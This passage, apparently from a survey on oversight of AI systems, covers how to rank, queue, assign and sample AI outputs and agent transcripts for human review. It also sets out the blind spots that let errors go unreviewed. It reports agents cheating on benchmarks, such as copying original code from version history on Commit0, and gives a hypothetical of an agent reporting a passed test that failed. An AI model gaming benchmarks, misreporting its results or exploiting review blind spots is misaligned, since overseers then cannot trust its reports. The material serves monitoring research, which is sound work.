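Park and colleagues tested their rule on 720 answers based on two public datasets, one about financial reports and one about scientific claims. They deliberately put errors of five types into half of the answers, and set how easy each type was to correct and how much impact it had. They assumed every review took the same effort, so the main test doesn't show how well the rule works when some reviews take longer than others.

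The two main rankings used the same risk score. The value ranking multiplied this score by the ease and impact for the type of error predicted from the answer and its source. The table shows the results for a budget of 20%, or 144 reviews, averaged over 32 runs.

| Ranking | Share of wrong answers left unreviewed | Share of wrong answers left unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.800 | 0.911 |
| Risk | 0.605 | 0.881 |
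| Value | 0.600 | 0.716 |

An answer counts as repaired if it is on the review list and a fixed rule can derive the correction from the evidence; no person made the repairs. Of the 360 wrong answers, about 43 counted as repaired under the risk ranking and about 102 under the value ranking.

With 144 reviews and 360 wrong answers, at least 60% of the wrong answers must go unreviewed. Both rankings were at or near that limit, so their near tie doesn't show that they are equally good at finding errors. The researchers also varied the share of wrong answers. When only 5% were wrong, the rankings again left almost equal shares of them unreviewed (0.155 for risk and 0.156 for value), but the value ranking left a smaller share unrepaired (0.551 compared with 0.632). A 5% error rate is still 50 times the base rate of 0.1% in the worked example.

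The gain in repairs came from choosing different errors, as the results of one run show.

| Type of error | Ease of correction | Impact | Number in the set | Reviewed under the value ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 60 | 56 |
| Reversed direction, such as "rose" for "fell" | 0.81 | 1 | 60 | 30 |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 60 | 13 |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 120 | 45 |
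| Distorted scope | 0.09 | 2 | 60 | 0 |

Every answer with a distorted scope went unreviewed, a problem the next section covers. The value ranking also favored errors with little impact. Weighted by impact, the share of wrong answers left unreviewed was 0.549 under the risk ranking and 0.668 under the value ranking.

Whether that is a defect depends on what reviewers can do. If they can only make repairs, the value ranking still prevented more harm. Repairable errors in the benchmark have an impact of at most 2, so the risk ranking's 43 repairs removed at most 86 units of impact, while the value ranking's 102 repairs removed at least 102. But a reviewer who finds a wrong conclusion can often withhold the answer or send it to a specialist, and the benchmark doesn't count either action as a benefit. If withholding is an option, almost every error is easy to deal with, so the share of impact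 left unreviewed is the better measure, and sorting by risk alone did better on it.

The result also depends on numbers that Park and colleagues chose. They calculated the ease of correction from two scores they gave each type, one for whether the evidence shows what to correct and one for whether there is a single clear correction. Raising both scores by 0.2 for every type erased the value ranking's advantage, leaving 0.888 of wrong answers unrepaired compared with 0.881 for the risk ranking. When they changed the scores at random by up to 0.3, the value ranking still did better in 84% of trials. Rewording the answers to remove telltale phrases cut its lead from 0.165 to 0.077.

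The ranking depends just as much on the impact scale. For answers that are equally likely to be wrong, the table puts wrong numbers first, with a value of 1 × 1 = 1, and wrong conclusions fourth, with 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. If the three impact levels were 1, 3 and 10 instead of 1, 2 and 3, wrong conclusions would have a value of 2 and come first. A team that uses impact levels only as labels for "low", "medium" and "high" should therefore not multiply by them.

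There are no established values for how easy it is to correct the problems found in transcripts. A team could estimate its own by recording what kind of problem each review found, what someone did about it and how many minutes it took. After a few hundred reviews, the team would know which kinds of problem regularly lead to a change.

### When cases arrive faster than people can read them

A backlog can build up when people have to read every output that a rule flags, or every output without a score, instead of a fixed number of outputs. Waiting then reduces the value of a review. For example, reading the transcript of an agent that is deleting files is worth much more while the agent is still running.

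Suppose one reviewer handles an average of 10 cases an hour, and cases arrive at random times. If the review times follow an exponential distribution, in which short reviews are common and long ones rare, the mean time from arrival to the end of the review is

$$\frac{1}{10-\text{arrivals per hour}} \text{ hours.}$$

If a reviewer can handle 10 cases an hour and 8 arrive each hour, a case takes half an hour on average from arrival to the end of its review. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, it takes two hours, so 19% more work makes cases take four times as long. At 10 or more, the queue grows without limit. Delays rise this steeply because cases arrive in bursts, and a reviewer who is busy 95% of the time has little slack for catching up.

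A more general formula, which Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply to people who check AI drafts, shows the effect of uneven review times:

$$\text{mean wait} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1+v}{2}\cdot s$$

In this formula, ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, s is the mean review time, and v is the variance of the review times divided by s². The table shows the total time, which is the wait plus s, for a mean review time of six minutes.

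| Arrivals per hour | Every review takes six minutes (v = 0) | Exponential review times (v = 1) | A few very long reviews (v = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 minutes | 30 minutes | 66 minutes |
| 9.5 | 63 minutes | 2 hours | 4 hours 51 minutes |

In the last column, for example, 19 of 20 cases might take just over three minutes and the other almost an hour. Agent transcripts vary greatly in length, so this may be the most realistic column. Sending very long transcripts to a separate reviewer keeps them from holding up the short ones, but leaves that person less time for the main queue.

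Missed errors add to the queue when they come back as new work. If 5% of cases return and each takes another 30 minutes, the average case takes 7.5 minutes instead of 6. One reviewer can then handle only 8 cases an hour, so even at 8 arrivals an hour the queue grows without limit. Faster reviews may therefore lengthen the queue if they miss more errors.

In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer with a long queue should check fewer drafts, and check even some risky ones less thoroughly, because each review delays every draft behind it. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, use the same idea to derive a threshold, under which people should review a case if the expected harm of skipping it is greater than the direct cost of the review plus the harm from the delay it causes.

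Suppose the expected harm is $100 times the risk score and a review costs $5 in labor. If reviews cause no delay, the team should review every case with a score above 0.05. If each additional review causes $25 worth of delay, the threshold rises to 0.30. If the model then becomes less reliable, so that the same score means twice the harm, and the cost of delay stays the same, the threshold falls to 0.15.

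The cost of delay would probably change, since a less reliable model also sends reviewers more cases. Wang and Rachev show that, beyond a certain point, no threshold can meet the safety standard without the queue growing endlessly. The team then has to add reviewers or use the model less. Both papers are theoretical, and a real team would have trouble putting a dollar value on delay, but a rising threshold is an easy warning sign to monitor. If the cutoff has moved from 0.05 to 0.30 over a month, reviewers are skipping cases they would have read before, even if their output looks steady.

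Spending more on automation can also shorten the queue. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) models a service in which more expensive chatbot attempts are more likely to resolve a task, and people take over the unresolved ones. It argues that the service must choose the chatbot attempt and the order of human work together, based on the current queue. A review team could similarly pay for a stronger judge model when the backlog is long.

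### Dividing cases among experts

When a team has several experts, giving each case to the best available person can waste that person's time. Suppose two experts can each take one more case, and a program has estimated how likely each expert is to judge a given case correctly.

| Case | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 90% |
| Y | 90% | 60% |

If X arrives first and goes to expert 1, Y has to go to expert 2, and the team can expect 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55 correct verdicts. If Y goes to expert 1 and X to expert 2, the team can expect 1.80. The best assignment depends on how much better one expert is than the other on each case.

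*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for whole batches. One model estimates how likely a classifier is to be right about each case. Another estimates the same for each expert, using past cases that were each judged by only one expert. A solver then assigns the cases to maximize the expected number of correct decisions while giving each expert the agreed number of cases. The models can also give more weight to costly errors.

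The tests used fraud alerts on synthetic bank account applications and teams of nine simulated analysts. The researchers compared their method with one that gives each case to the expert with the highest estimate, or to the next-best expert if that person is fully booked. They report that their method reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average and did significantly better in five of six scenarios. In the remaining scenario, it wasn't clearly better than random assignment.

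The method learned what each analyst was good at from about 2,900 past decisions per analyst, or some 26,000 for the team. A team that reviews 200 transcripts a week would need two and a half years to collect that many. The simulated analysts' errors also followed a formula based on the features of each case, and real experts may be less predictable.

In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) learn each expert's strengths while the work is going on. They prove that the best rule gives every expert a penalty and assigns each case to the expert with the highest expected accuracy minus penalty. In the example, a penalty of 0.2 for expert 1 gives that expert 0.75 on X, compared with 0.90 for expert 2, so X goes to expert 2. On Y, expert 1 has 0.70 and expert 2 has 0.60, so Y goes to expert 1. Any penalty between 0.05 and 0.30 for expert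 1 gives the same result.

Nobody knows the right penalties in advance, so the program adjusts them. The penalty for assigning a case to an expert rises when that expert receives more than the agreed share of cases and gradually falls otherwise. In tests with classifiers, language models and recorded human judgments of images, this method worked better than random assignment at every division of the workload. Assigning cases in batches of 100 improved the results slightly, but very large batches made them worse because the program learned too slowly.

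In these tests, the program received the correct answer right after each decision. A team reviewing transcripts usually has only the expert's verdict, so it would need second opinions on some cases to learn who is reliable on which subjects. Wu and colleagues name delayed and noisy feedback as a limitation, along with their simple task descriptions.

Assignment by skill can also make good experts look bad. Alves and colleagues warn that a system may send the hardest cases to the strongest analyst, whose error rate then rises. They suggest occasionally giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which allows a fair comparison and provides new training data.

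### Clearing answers without review

A team can also shorten its queue by letting low-risk outputs through unread. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem et al., 2025) tried this with answers to questions about contracts. Its judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, splits an answer into statements, labels each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and lists important points the answer leaves out. The correctness score is the share of statements that are correct, excluding irrelevant ones. The relevance score combines two shares, one that falls with irrelevant statements and one that falls with missing points.

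The rule clears an answer if its correctness score is 1 and its relevance score is at least 0.80, or 0.85 on the public LegalBench data. At the 0.80 threshold, the rule can clear an answer that lacks a third of what it should contain, because an answer with two correct statements and one important omission scores exactly 0.80.

| | Company data | LegalBench |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 870 | 150 |
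| Cleared | 270 (31%) | 51 (34%) |
| Mean human score for correctness of cleared answers | 0.97 to 1.00, by type of contract | 0.96 |
| Mean human score for relevance of cleared answers | 0.91 to 0.97, by type of contract | 0.86 |

The human scores are high, but most of the answers were already good. Enguehard and colleagues mention that typically more than 90% are fully correct, so clearing answers at random would also have produced a high average. Averages can also hide serious errors, since a mean of 0.96 for 51 answers could come from eight mostly correct answers or two completely wrong ones, with the rest fully correct. The LegalBench count of 150 excludes 20 partly or wholly incorrect answers that the researchers wrote for their other tests. Those 20 would have been a better test of whether the rule lets bad answers through.

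The paper reports time savings of "up to 50%" on the company data and "up to 30%" on LegalBench. The 50% figure applies only to nondisclosure agreements. Across all nine types of contract, the total falls 31%, from 107 hours to about 74. These savings are estimates, apparently based on the share of answers cleared, which assumes that a cleared answer would have taken as long to review as any other. If the rule mostly clears short, simple answers, the true savings are smaller.

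The rule also ignores the impact of a mistake. An answer about the title of a contract has to meet the same threshold as one about exceptions to a ban on competing. Under the review value formula, a team would set a stricter threshold where a mistake would do more harm, and might accept answers about titles without review even if their scores were mediocre.

Because the rule relies on thresholds, a lenient judge will clear too much. Of the 212 labeling errors by their judge that Enguehard and colleagues examined, 90 came from being too lenient about missing detail. They also tested Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller, cheaper model, on a set where human reviewers had labeled 24 statements incorrect. It labeled none incorrect, so every answer with at least one correct statement would have received a perfect correctness score. After training on human-labeled examples, three versions of it labeled between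 zero and three statements incorrect. Adding artificial errors to the training data raised the number to 23 in one version, but overall agreement with the human labels fell slightly, and the total doesn't show whether those 23 were the ones the reviewers had labeled incorrect.

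## Getting different kinds of anomaly into the list

In Park and colleagues' test, the value ranking left out every answer with a distorted scope because the researchers had rated those errors as nearly impossible to repair. A list can also miss a whole kind of problem by accident. Precision and recall won't reveal this gap, because they count a hundred copies of one fault the same as a hundred different faults.

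### A list with 98 hits

A company's general ledger records its transactions as postings, and auditors can check only a few of them in detail. In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev altered 1.5% of the postings in four real client ledgers, which had between 3,461 and 279,975 postings each. The changes created five types of anomaly: an extreme amount, an extreme payment period, an account that appears nowhere else, a contra account (the account on the other side of the posting) that appears nowhere else, and a pair of familiar accounts that never occur together. Nine detectors ranked the postings in each ledger without using labels, and the review budget was 100 postings.

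On the largest ledger, principal component analysis (PCA) and two neural networks, an autoencoder and a variational autoencoder, put an average of 98 anomalies in the first 100 places. At least 95.8 of those 98 were postings to new accounts. An auditor using this list would therefore see almost none of the ledger's 3,864 anomalies of the other four types.

This happened because of an assumption built into the detectors, combined with the way the researchers encoded the data. All three detectors learn the main patterns in the data and give high scores to postings that don't fit them. The encoding gave each account its own column, with a 1 for postings that use the account and a 0 for the rest. A new account therefore produced a column with a single 1, which didn't fit any learned pattern.

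There were many more contra accounts, 12,359 on the largest ledger, and only the 20 most common got their own columns. A new one appeared only as a low value in a frequency column. No detector found more than 15% of the new contra accounts on any ledger, although on three ledgers the review budget was large enough to include all of them. In the other account field, replacing a familiar number with a new one was the easiest change to find. A third kind of autoencoder, which used learned embeddings for the accounts, also found at most 20% of the new accounts.

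Transcripts require similar choices. If every tool has its own column, the only transcript to use a particular tool may rank at the top of the list, while the tool's use might barely change an embedding of the full text.

### Measures that count types

Gronewald and colleagues propose several measures of what a list contains. Type coverage at k is the number of anomaly types with at least one case among the first k outputs. The first-hit rank of a type is the number of outputs a reviewer must read to reach its first case, so the largest first-hit rank is the number they must read to see every type at least once.

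Coverage gives the same credit for one hit as for fifty. Fair-share type recall also takes the number of hits into account, but only up to a cap for each type. The caps come from dividing the budget equally. A type with fewer cases than its share gets a cap equal to its number of cases, and the other types split what is left over. With T types, f_t hits of type t among the first k outputs, and a cap of c_t,

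$$\text{fair-share type recall at } k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\frac{\min(f_t,\,c_t)}{c_t}.$$

Suppose there are three types with 300, 50 and 10 cases, and k = 100. An equal share would be 33 places, but the smallest type has only 10 cases, so the other two get 45 places each.

| | Type 1 (300 cases) | Type 2 (50 cases) | Type 3 (10 cases) | Precision | Type coverage | Fair-share type recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
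| Cap | 45 | 45 | 10 | | | |
| List A | 98 hits | 0 | 0 | 98% | 1 | (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.33 |
| List B | 15 hits | 15 hits | 5 hits | 35% | 3 | (0.33 + 0.33 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.39 |

List B scores higher than list A with about a third as many hits. This scoring weights all types equally, which is a convention and can be wrong. If type 1 is data theft and the others are minor, a team can replace the equal weights of 1/3 with, for example, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. List A then scores 0.50 and list B 0.38.

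On three of the four client ledgers, the detector with the most hits was not the one with the highest fair-share type recall.

| Postings in ledger | Most hits in 100 reviews | Its fair-share type recall | Highest fair-share type recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,461 | Nearest neighbor, 40 | 0.57 | Variational autoencoder, 0.65 |
| 5,080 | Nearest neighbor, 29 | 0.29 | Autoencoder, 0.38 |
| 17,505 | Nearest neighbor, 42 | 0.31 to 0.32 | Nearest neighbor |
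| 279,975 | PCA and both autoencoders, 98 | 0.20 to 0.23 | Nearest neighbor, 0.28 to 0.34 |

The nearest-neighbor detector scores each posting by its distance to the fifth-nearest other posting. It found extreme amounts and payment periods well but missed most new accounts, which kept it from leading on the two smallest ledgers. On the largest ledger, it ranked first with only 34 hits because they covered more than one type of anomaly.

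The result for the largest ledger is less certain than it looks because the researchers kept only the averages of five runs. A detector that finds one type of anomaly in some runs and another type in others looks more varied on average than it is in any single run. The three leaders' low score also holds for single runs, but the single-run nearest-neighbor score could be lower than the table shows.

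### Fewer hits, more types

The researchers also used a public synthetic ledger with 102,429 journal entries, including 850 anomalies of eight types. Its generator defined the anomalies independently of this test, although Gronewald had helped create that ledger too. Because the full rankings were available, it was possible to see how far down them an auditor would have to read.

| Detector | Hits in first 1,000 | Types seen in first 1,000 | Reviews needed to see all eight types |
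|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | 215 | 6 | 4,641 |
| PCA | 101 | 5 | 5,529 |
| Tail probability of each field | 83 | 6 | 1,103 |
| Histogram of each field | 67 | 7 | 1,386 |

Of these four detectors, the two that look at each field separately had the fewest hits but reached every type much sooner. Fair-share type recall would not have shown this, because it ranked all nine detectors in the same order as precision at both 100 and 1,000 reviews. Coverage gives the histogram detector full credit for one type, even though it found only 1 of that type's 20 cases.

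Both of these detectors also started badly. At least 96 of the first 100 entries from each were legitimate entries on rarely used accounts, such as rent and wages. PCA and the two autoencoders had the same problem on this ledger.

The nearest-neighbor detector took 4,641 reviews to reach one type of anomaly, a payment matched to an unrelated transaction. Even a classifier trained with labels ranked none of the 20 cases in its first 1,000 entries. Both methods scored one line at a time, and each line looked normal by itself. When the researchers compared every such payment with the entry it referred to, all 20 cases ranked in the first 1,000. Some faults in agents probably have the same structure. If one agent reports that a test passed and another agent's transcript shows it failing, a program that scores each transcript separately may score both as normal.

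### Feedback brought more of the same

Gronewald and colleagues tested whether reviewers' labels help a detector find new types of anomaly. They used DeepSAD, which pushes labeled anomalies away from normal data. A simulated auditor read the 25 highest-ranked entries, the network was retrained with their true labels, and the auditor then read the next 25, for four rounds. They compared the results with the first 100 entries of the starting ranking, which an auditor would have read without feedback.

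On the public ledger, average hits per 100 reviews rose from 40.0 to 68.3, but type coverage rose only from 2.7 to 3.0. Since retraining can change a ranking even without new information, the researchers also ran a control with the same retraining but without the labels.

| Run | Starting ranking | Feedback with labels | Retraining without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 hits, 2 types | 71 hits, 3 types | 61 hits, 3 types |
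| 2 | 37 hits, 3 types | 64 hits, 3 types | 35 hits, 3 types |
| 3 | 64 hits, 3 types | 70 hits, 3 types | 25 hits, 4 types |
| Average | 40.0 hits, 2.7 types | 68.3 hits, 3.0 types | 40.3 hits, 3.3 types |

On average, the labels account for all of the gain in hits but none of the gain in coverage. But retraining without labels more than tripled the hits in run 1 and cut them by more than half in run 3, so three runs are too few to say how much the labels add.

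The evidence that labels narrow the list is more consistent. The most common type made up 79% to 91% of the hits in each run with labels, compared with 57% to 80% without them. In run 3, the number of listed entries with unusually high amounts fell from 46 to 9 after feedback, while the number involving a hidden bank account rose from 15 to 55. Four of the eight types did not appear in any run, with or without labels.

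The simulated auditor always read from the top of the list, so the test doesn't show what happens when a team reserves some reviews for other outputs. On the client ledgers, feedback added between 17 and 49 hits, but the researchers had not recorded which types of anomaly these were. No published study seems to have repeated the experiment on model outputs. The mechanism doesn't depend on accounting, but it is unknown whether feedback narrows a list of transcripts as much as it narrowed the simulated auditor's list.

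### What variety costs in hits

Giving places on the list to lower-ranked outputs usually reduces the total number of hits. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of the hits among the added outputs are of a new type.

Giving several detectors their own places on the list can add variety. Gronewald and colleagues suggest combining detectors but didn't test this. Their results allow a rough estimate of the effect, assuming that the detectors' lists barely overlap. On the largest client ledger, the autoencoder's first 50 postings contain 48 anomalies and the nearest-neighbor detector's first 50 contain 13 or 14. A shared list would therefore have about 62 hits instead of 98, and nearly all of the nearest-neighbor hits would be of types other than new accounts. On the ledger with 17,505 postings, the nearest-neighbor detector alone finds 42 anomalies but no new accounts. Giving half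 of its places to PCA would lower the total only to 38 or 39 and add nearly all of the 21 new accounts.

Sharing also means that reviewers get only half as far down each list. On the public ledger, reviewers who alternated between the nearest-neighbor and histogram detectors would see all eight types within 1,648 reviews, compared with 4,641 for nearest neighbor alone. But after 1,000 reviews they would have seen six types, the same as with nearest neighbor alone and one fewer than with the histograms alone. Pairing nearest neighbor with PCA would be worse than using either alone, because both rank the mismatched payments far down their lists, and a reviewer alternating between them might need about 9,300 reviews to see one.

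**Quotas** reserve places for each known type or cluster. *Improving traffic sign recognition by active search* (2021) ranked images separately for each of 25 rare signs, using a network's estimate of how likely each image was to show that sign, and labeled the top 50 in each ranking. This kept common signs from crowding out rare ones. *INSURE-Dial* (2026) used quotas to choose transcripts of insurance calls, so that the sample included calls in which the representative couldn't find the patient's record as well as routine ones. Dubois and colleagues give the example of mental health crises, which might make up 5% of conversations but deserve a much larger share of the reviews.

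A quota guarantees that someone reviews outputs from each group, but there may be little to find. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) set a target of 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from every benchmark, but the researchers still had trouble reaching 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of how many violations the scanner caught remained imprecise. Small quotas also miss a lot. Three reviews in a cluster have about an even chance of finding an output that deserves attention if one in five does, but only a 6% chance if one in fifty does.

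**A discount for repeats** is more flexible. Each time an output from a cluster goes on the list, the program multiplies the scores of the remaining outputs in that cluster by, say, one half. Suppose cluster A has outputs that score 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86, while B and C have one each, at 0.60 and 0.30. If the list holds four outputs, ranking by score alone selects all three from A and then the one from B. With the discount, the order is A, B, A, C. If the scores are probabilities of a hit, the expected number of hits falls from 3.24 to 2.68, but the reviewer sees three clusters instead of two.

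Search engines have long used discounts like this to evaluate lists of results. Gronewald and colleagues chose fixed caps instead because a discount does not depend on how large a type is. With a discount factor of one half, the fifth case of a type is worth only a sixteenth as much as the first, even if the type's fair share would be 20 places.

**Removing near-duplicates** is usually the easiest remedy. If 40 transcripts show the same fault for the same reason, the reviewer can read one, with a note that there are 39 more. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of AI agents registered on blockchains, found that 49,187 agents shared one template description. The researchers counted each distinct description once before clustering. Reading the 50 most common descriptions covered 77.3% of the agents that had a usable description.

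A posting with five exact copies has a distance of zero to its fifth nearest neighbor, so the nearest-neighbor detector puts it at the very end of the list. It has a chance to look rare only if the team removes the copies before scoring. Merging near-duplicates could also hide a dangerous case if they differ in an important detail. For example, two agents may run the same commands, one on a test server and the other on a live one.

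The diverse batches that Das and colleagues tested cost them almost no hits, probably because every candidate was already among the ten highest-scoring outputs.

### When nobody knows the types

These remedies are harder to use on new model behavior, because nobody has a list of its types. Several recent tools try to build such a list by clustering transcripts. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that splits agent transcripts into steps, computes an embedding for each step and groups similar ones. A language model names each cluster after reading only a small sample from it, which limits how much it has to read when there are millions of steps. Docent, a tool from the research organization Transluce, first has a model check every transcript for a given behavior, then clusters the model's answers. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, the tool can keep splitting clusters until each is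 specific enough to act on.

Clusters do not necessarily match types of fault, however. *TraceDance* (2026) sorted 20,000 real agent sessions into 20 clusters by subject area and another 20 by task. A quota for each cluster would spread the reviews over many subjects, but reviewers could still see the same fault in all of them. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) clustered sentences from a model's reasoning using the model's internal activations. One common algorithm left 77.1% of the sentences outside any cluster. Another assigned every sentence to a cluster, but its clusters barely matched the sentences' functions (agreement of 0.131 on a scale from 0 to 1).

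The number of types also depends on how finely the program divides them. *ProbeAgent* (2026) turned 1,244 agent failures into 536 descriptions of failure modes. A team with time for 200 reviews couldn't look at even one example of each. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), by contrast, merges its clusters into at most eight categories for each aspect of behavior. Type coverage is of little use unless the team uses the same level of detail for every list.

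That pipeline also adds every leftover output to the most similar cluster. This makes sense for describing typical behavior, but a new kind of failure is likely to be among the leftovers. Dar's simplest method has the same weakness because it assigns each new step to the nearest existing cluster. Dar warns that old clusters can give a misleading view of new data. A newer option in *Taxi* lets a decision model answer "none of these". The outputs that get this answer should form their own group, with places reserved for it on the review list.

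Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, measured how quickly such a tool leads a reviewer to a problem. Their program looks for actions that are common in one group of transcripts and rare in others, such as those of different models on the same benchmark. It works as follows:

1. A language model summarizes each action and its purpose in two short lines, leaving out details of the task.
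2. The program computes an embedding of each summary and places it on a two-dimensional map.
3. At each point on the map, it subtracts the average density of the other groups from the density of the group under review.
4. It picks actions one at a time, favoring those with a large density difference that lie far from the actions already picked.

The researchers tested it on three sets of transcripts known to contain cheating. The table shows how many actions a reviewer would read, on average, before reaching the first clear case.

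| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Distance alone | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Picking actions only because they were far apart worked worse than picking at random. Li and colleagues found that spread-out picks worked best on all but one of their image collections, but they were choosing examples to train a detector. When the aim is to find cases, picking by distance alone gives reviewers many unusual examples with nothing wrong in them.

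Hodoscope revealed that agents on Commit0, a programming benchmark, could copy the original code from the project's version history, a fault nobody had reported. After the maintainers fixed it, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

These figures count the reviews needed to reach the first case, not the number of types that reviewers see. They also count only actions from the group that contained the cheating, so a reviewer who didn't know which of the five models on SWE-bench to suspect might read up to 15 actions instead of 3. Zhong and colleagues point out that the method loses its advantage when all groups misbehave equally, and that misbehavior in a single run may not form a visible cluster.

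A team without a list of types could therefore start with a few reviews per cluster and let its experts name what they find. *Learning to Detect Interesting Anomalies* (2022) describes a method that keeps a reserve class for undiscovered anomalies and lets the user decide how to divide the questions put to the expert between that class and the known ones. As experts name more types, the team can calculate coverage, but only of known types. Spending a share of reviews on randomly chosen outputs can reveal others, though rarely.

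Adding examples of a newly found type of anomaly to a judge's instructions can help or hurt, depending on the judge. When Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating, two older judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, improved, but GPT-5.4-mini got worse. At a 5% false alarm rate, the share of cheating transcripts it caught fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suspect that the examples made the judge focus too narrowly on those patterns, much as labels narrowed the auditor's list. A team can guard against this by running the old and new instructions side by side and reserving places in the review list for each version.

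## Reviewer error and estimates of what was missed

Suppose experts read the top 200 of 10,000 outputs and find 40 that deserve attention. The other 9,800 may contain none, in which case the base rate is 0.4% and the top 200 have perfect recall. Or they may contain 400, in which case the base rate is 4.4% and the top 200 included only one in eleven. The 200 labels would be the same in both cases, so the team can't tell which is true by studying them more closely.

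### Labels that exist only at the top

Statisticians call labels selective when an earlier decision determines which cases get labeled. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases that person. The paper models a decision-maker who computes a score and sees the true outcome only when the score reaches a threshold, as with a review cutoff. Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites work on it from 1983. If doctors order the definitive test for only some of the patients who took a first test, those patients give a distorted picture of the first test's accuracy.

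*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) observes that a model's average error isn't identified in this situation without further assumptions: even unlimited data of the same kind wouldn't reveal it. In the example, the labels alone allow any base rate from 0.4% to 98.4%. To get a single estimate, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that labels are missing at random (the second of the three possibilities described for missing scores) and that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label.

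A hard cutoff violates the second assumption, because an output below it has no chance of review. Reweighting the labeled outputs can't make up for kinds of output that nobody has labeled. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) warns that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even when the data include everything relevant. It proposes using cases that experts decide consistently, but a review team has no expert decisions about unreviewed outputs.

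### A random share below the cutoff

The remedy is to give every output a known chance of review. If output i has probability π_i of selection, and y_i is 1 when the reviewer finds that it deserves attention and 0 otherwise, the estimated number of deserving outputs in the whole pile is

$$\hat R=\sum_{i\ \text{reviewed}}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

An output with a 1 in 98 chance of selection counts as 98 if the team draws it and 0 if not, so on average it counts as 1. The estimate is therefore correct on average, even if the scores are poor.

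The team reads all of the top 200 outputs, so each finding there counts once. If the team also reads a random 100 of the other 9,800, each finding in that sample counts 98 times. The table shows what different sample results would mean when the top 200 contain 40 deserving outputs.

| Findings in 100 random reviews | Estimate below the cutoff | 95% interval | Recall of the top 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
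| 0 | 0 | 0 to almost 300 | at least 12% |
| 1 | 98 | roughly 2 to 530 | 7% to 95% |
| 3 | 294 | roughly 60 to 840 | 5% to 40% |

The limit in the first row is 289 because, if that many deserving outputs were below the cutoff, 100 random reviews would miss them all only 5% of the time. Finding none in 100 random reviews is therefore compatible with a list that misses seven out of eight deserving outputs.

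The weights are correct only if the draw follows the stated probabilities. A program has to choose the outputs, record each output's selection probability at the time, and include outputs without a score, preferably as a separate group. Reviewers have to read everything drawn. If they skip the longest transcripts, those transcripts effectively have no chance of selection.

### How large the share should be

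A team can start from the claim it wants to make. The table covers the case where 9,800 outputs fall below the cutoff and reviewers find no problems in the sample.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Random reviews needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 300 deserving outputs missed | about 100 |
| Fewer than 100 | about 290 |
| Fewer than 50 | about 570 |
| Fewer than 10 | about 2,540 |

Supporting the last claim requires reviewing a quarter of the pile, so few teams could make it from one week's reviews. But teams can combine samples from many weeks. A team that reads 20 random outputs a week has read 1,040 after a year. If none deserved attention, the team missed at most about 28 a week on average, though it could have missed many more in any one week.

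The number of findings lost depends on how often the last places on the review list produce one. If one in a hundred outputs there deserves attention, giving up 20 places a week loses the team one finding every five weeks, which seems worthwhile to learn whether the list works at all. If one in five does, giving up the same 20 places loses four findings a week, and it makes more sense to give up fewer places and pool the results over a longer time.

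### Uneven probabilities and model predictions

If every output is equally likely to be drawn, most of the sample will be outputs that are very unlikely to matter. Suppose that 80 of the 800 outputs just below the cutoff deserve review, as do 18 of the other 9,000. The team has 100 random reviews to estimate the true total of 98. The typical error in the table is the standard deviation of the estimate.

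| How the reviews are divided | Just below the cutoff | Rest | Weight of a finding in the rest | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same probability for all | 8 | 92 | 98 | 98 |
| Best division | 37 | 63 | 143 | 64 |
| Nearly all just below the cutoff | 90 | 10 | 900 | 130 |
| Halfway between the first and third rows | 49 | 51 | 177 | 66 |

With the best division, 100 reviews are as informative as about 230 with equal probabilities. But a team that trusts its scores too much, as in the third row, does worse than one that ignores them, because its estimate rises by 900 whenever one of its ten reviews in the rest finds something.

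Statisticians have developed this idea as active inference. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) concentrate labels on cases where a model is unsure and rely on its predictions elsewhere. They report the same accuracy with far fewer labels on data from opinion research, a census and protein studies. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) describes the weakness seen in the third row. When uncertainty scores are poor, a few extreme probabilities make the estimate noisy and the interval wide.

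A simple protection is to mix the two sets of probabilities. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) uses

$$\pi_i=\tau\,\pi_i^{\text{score}}+(1-\tau)\,\frac{n}{N},$$

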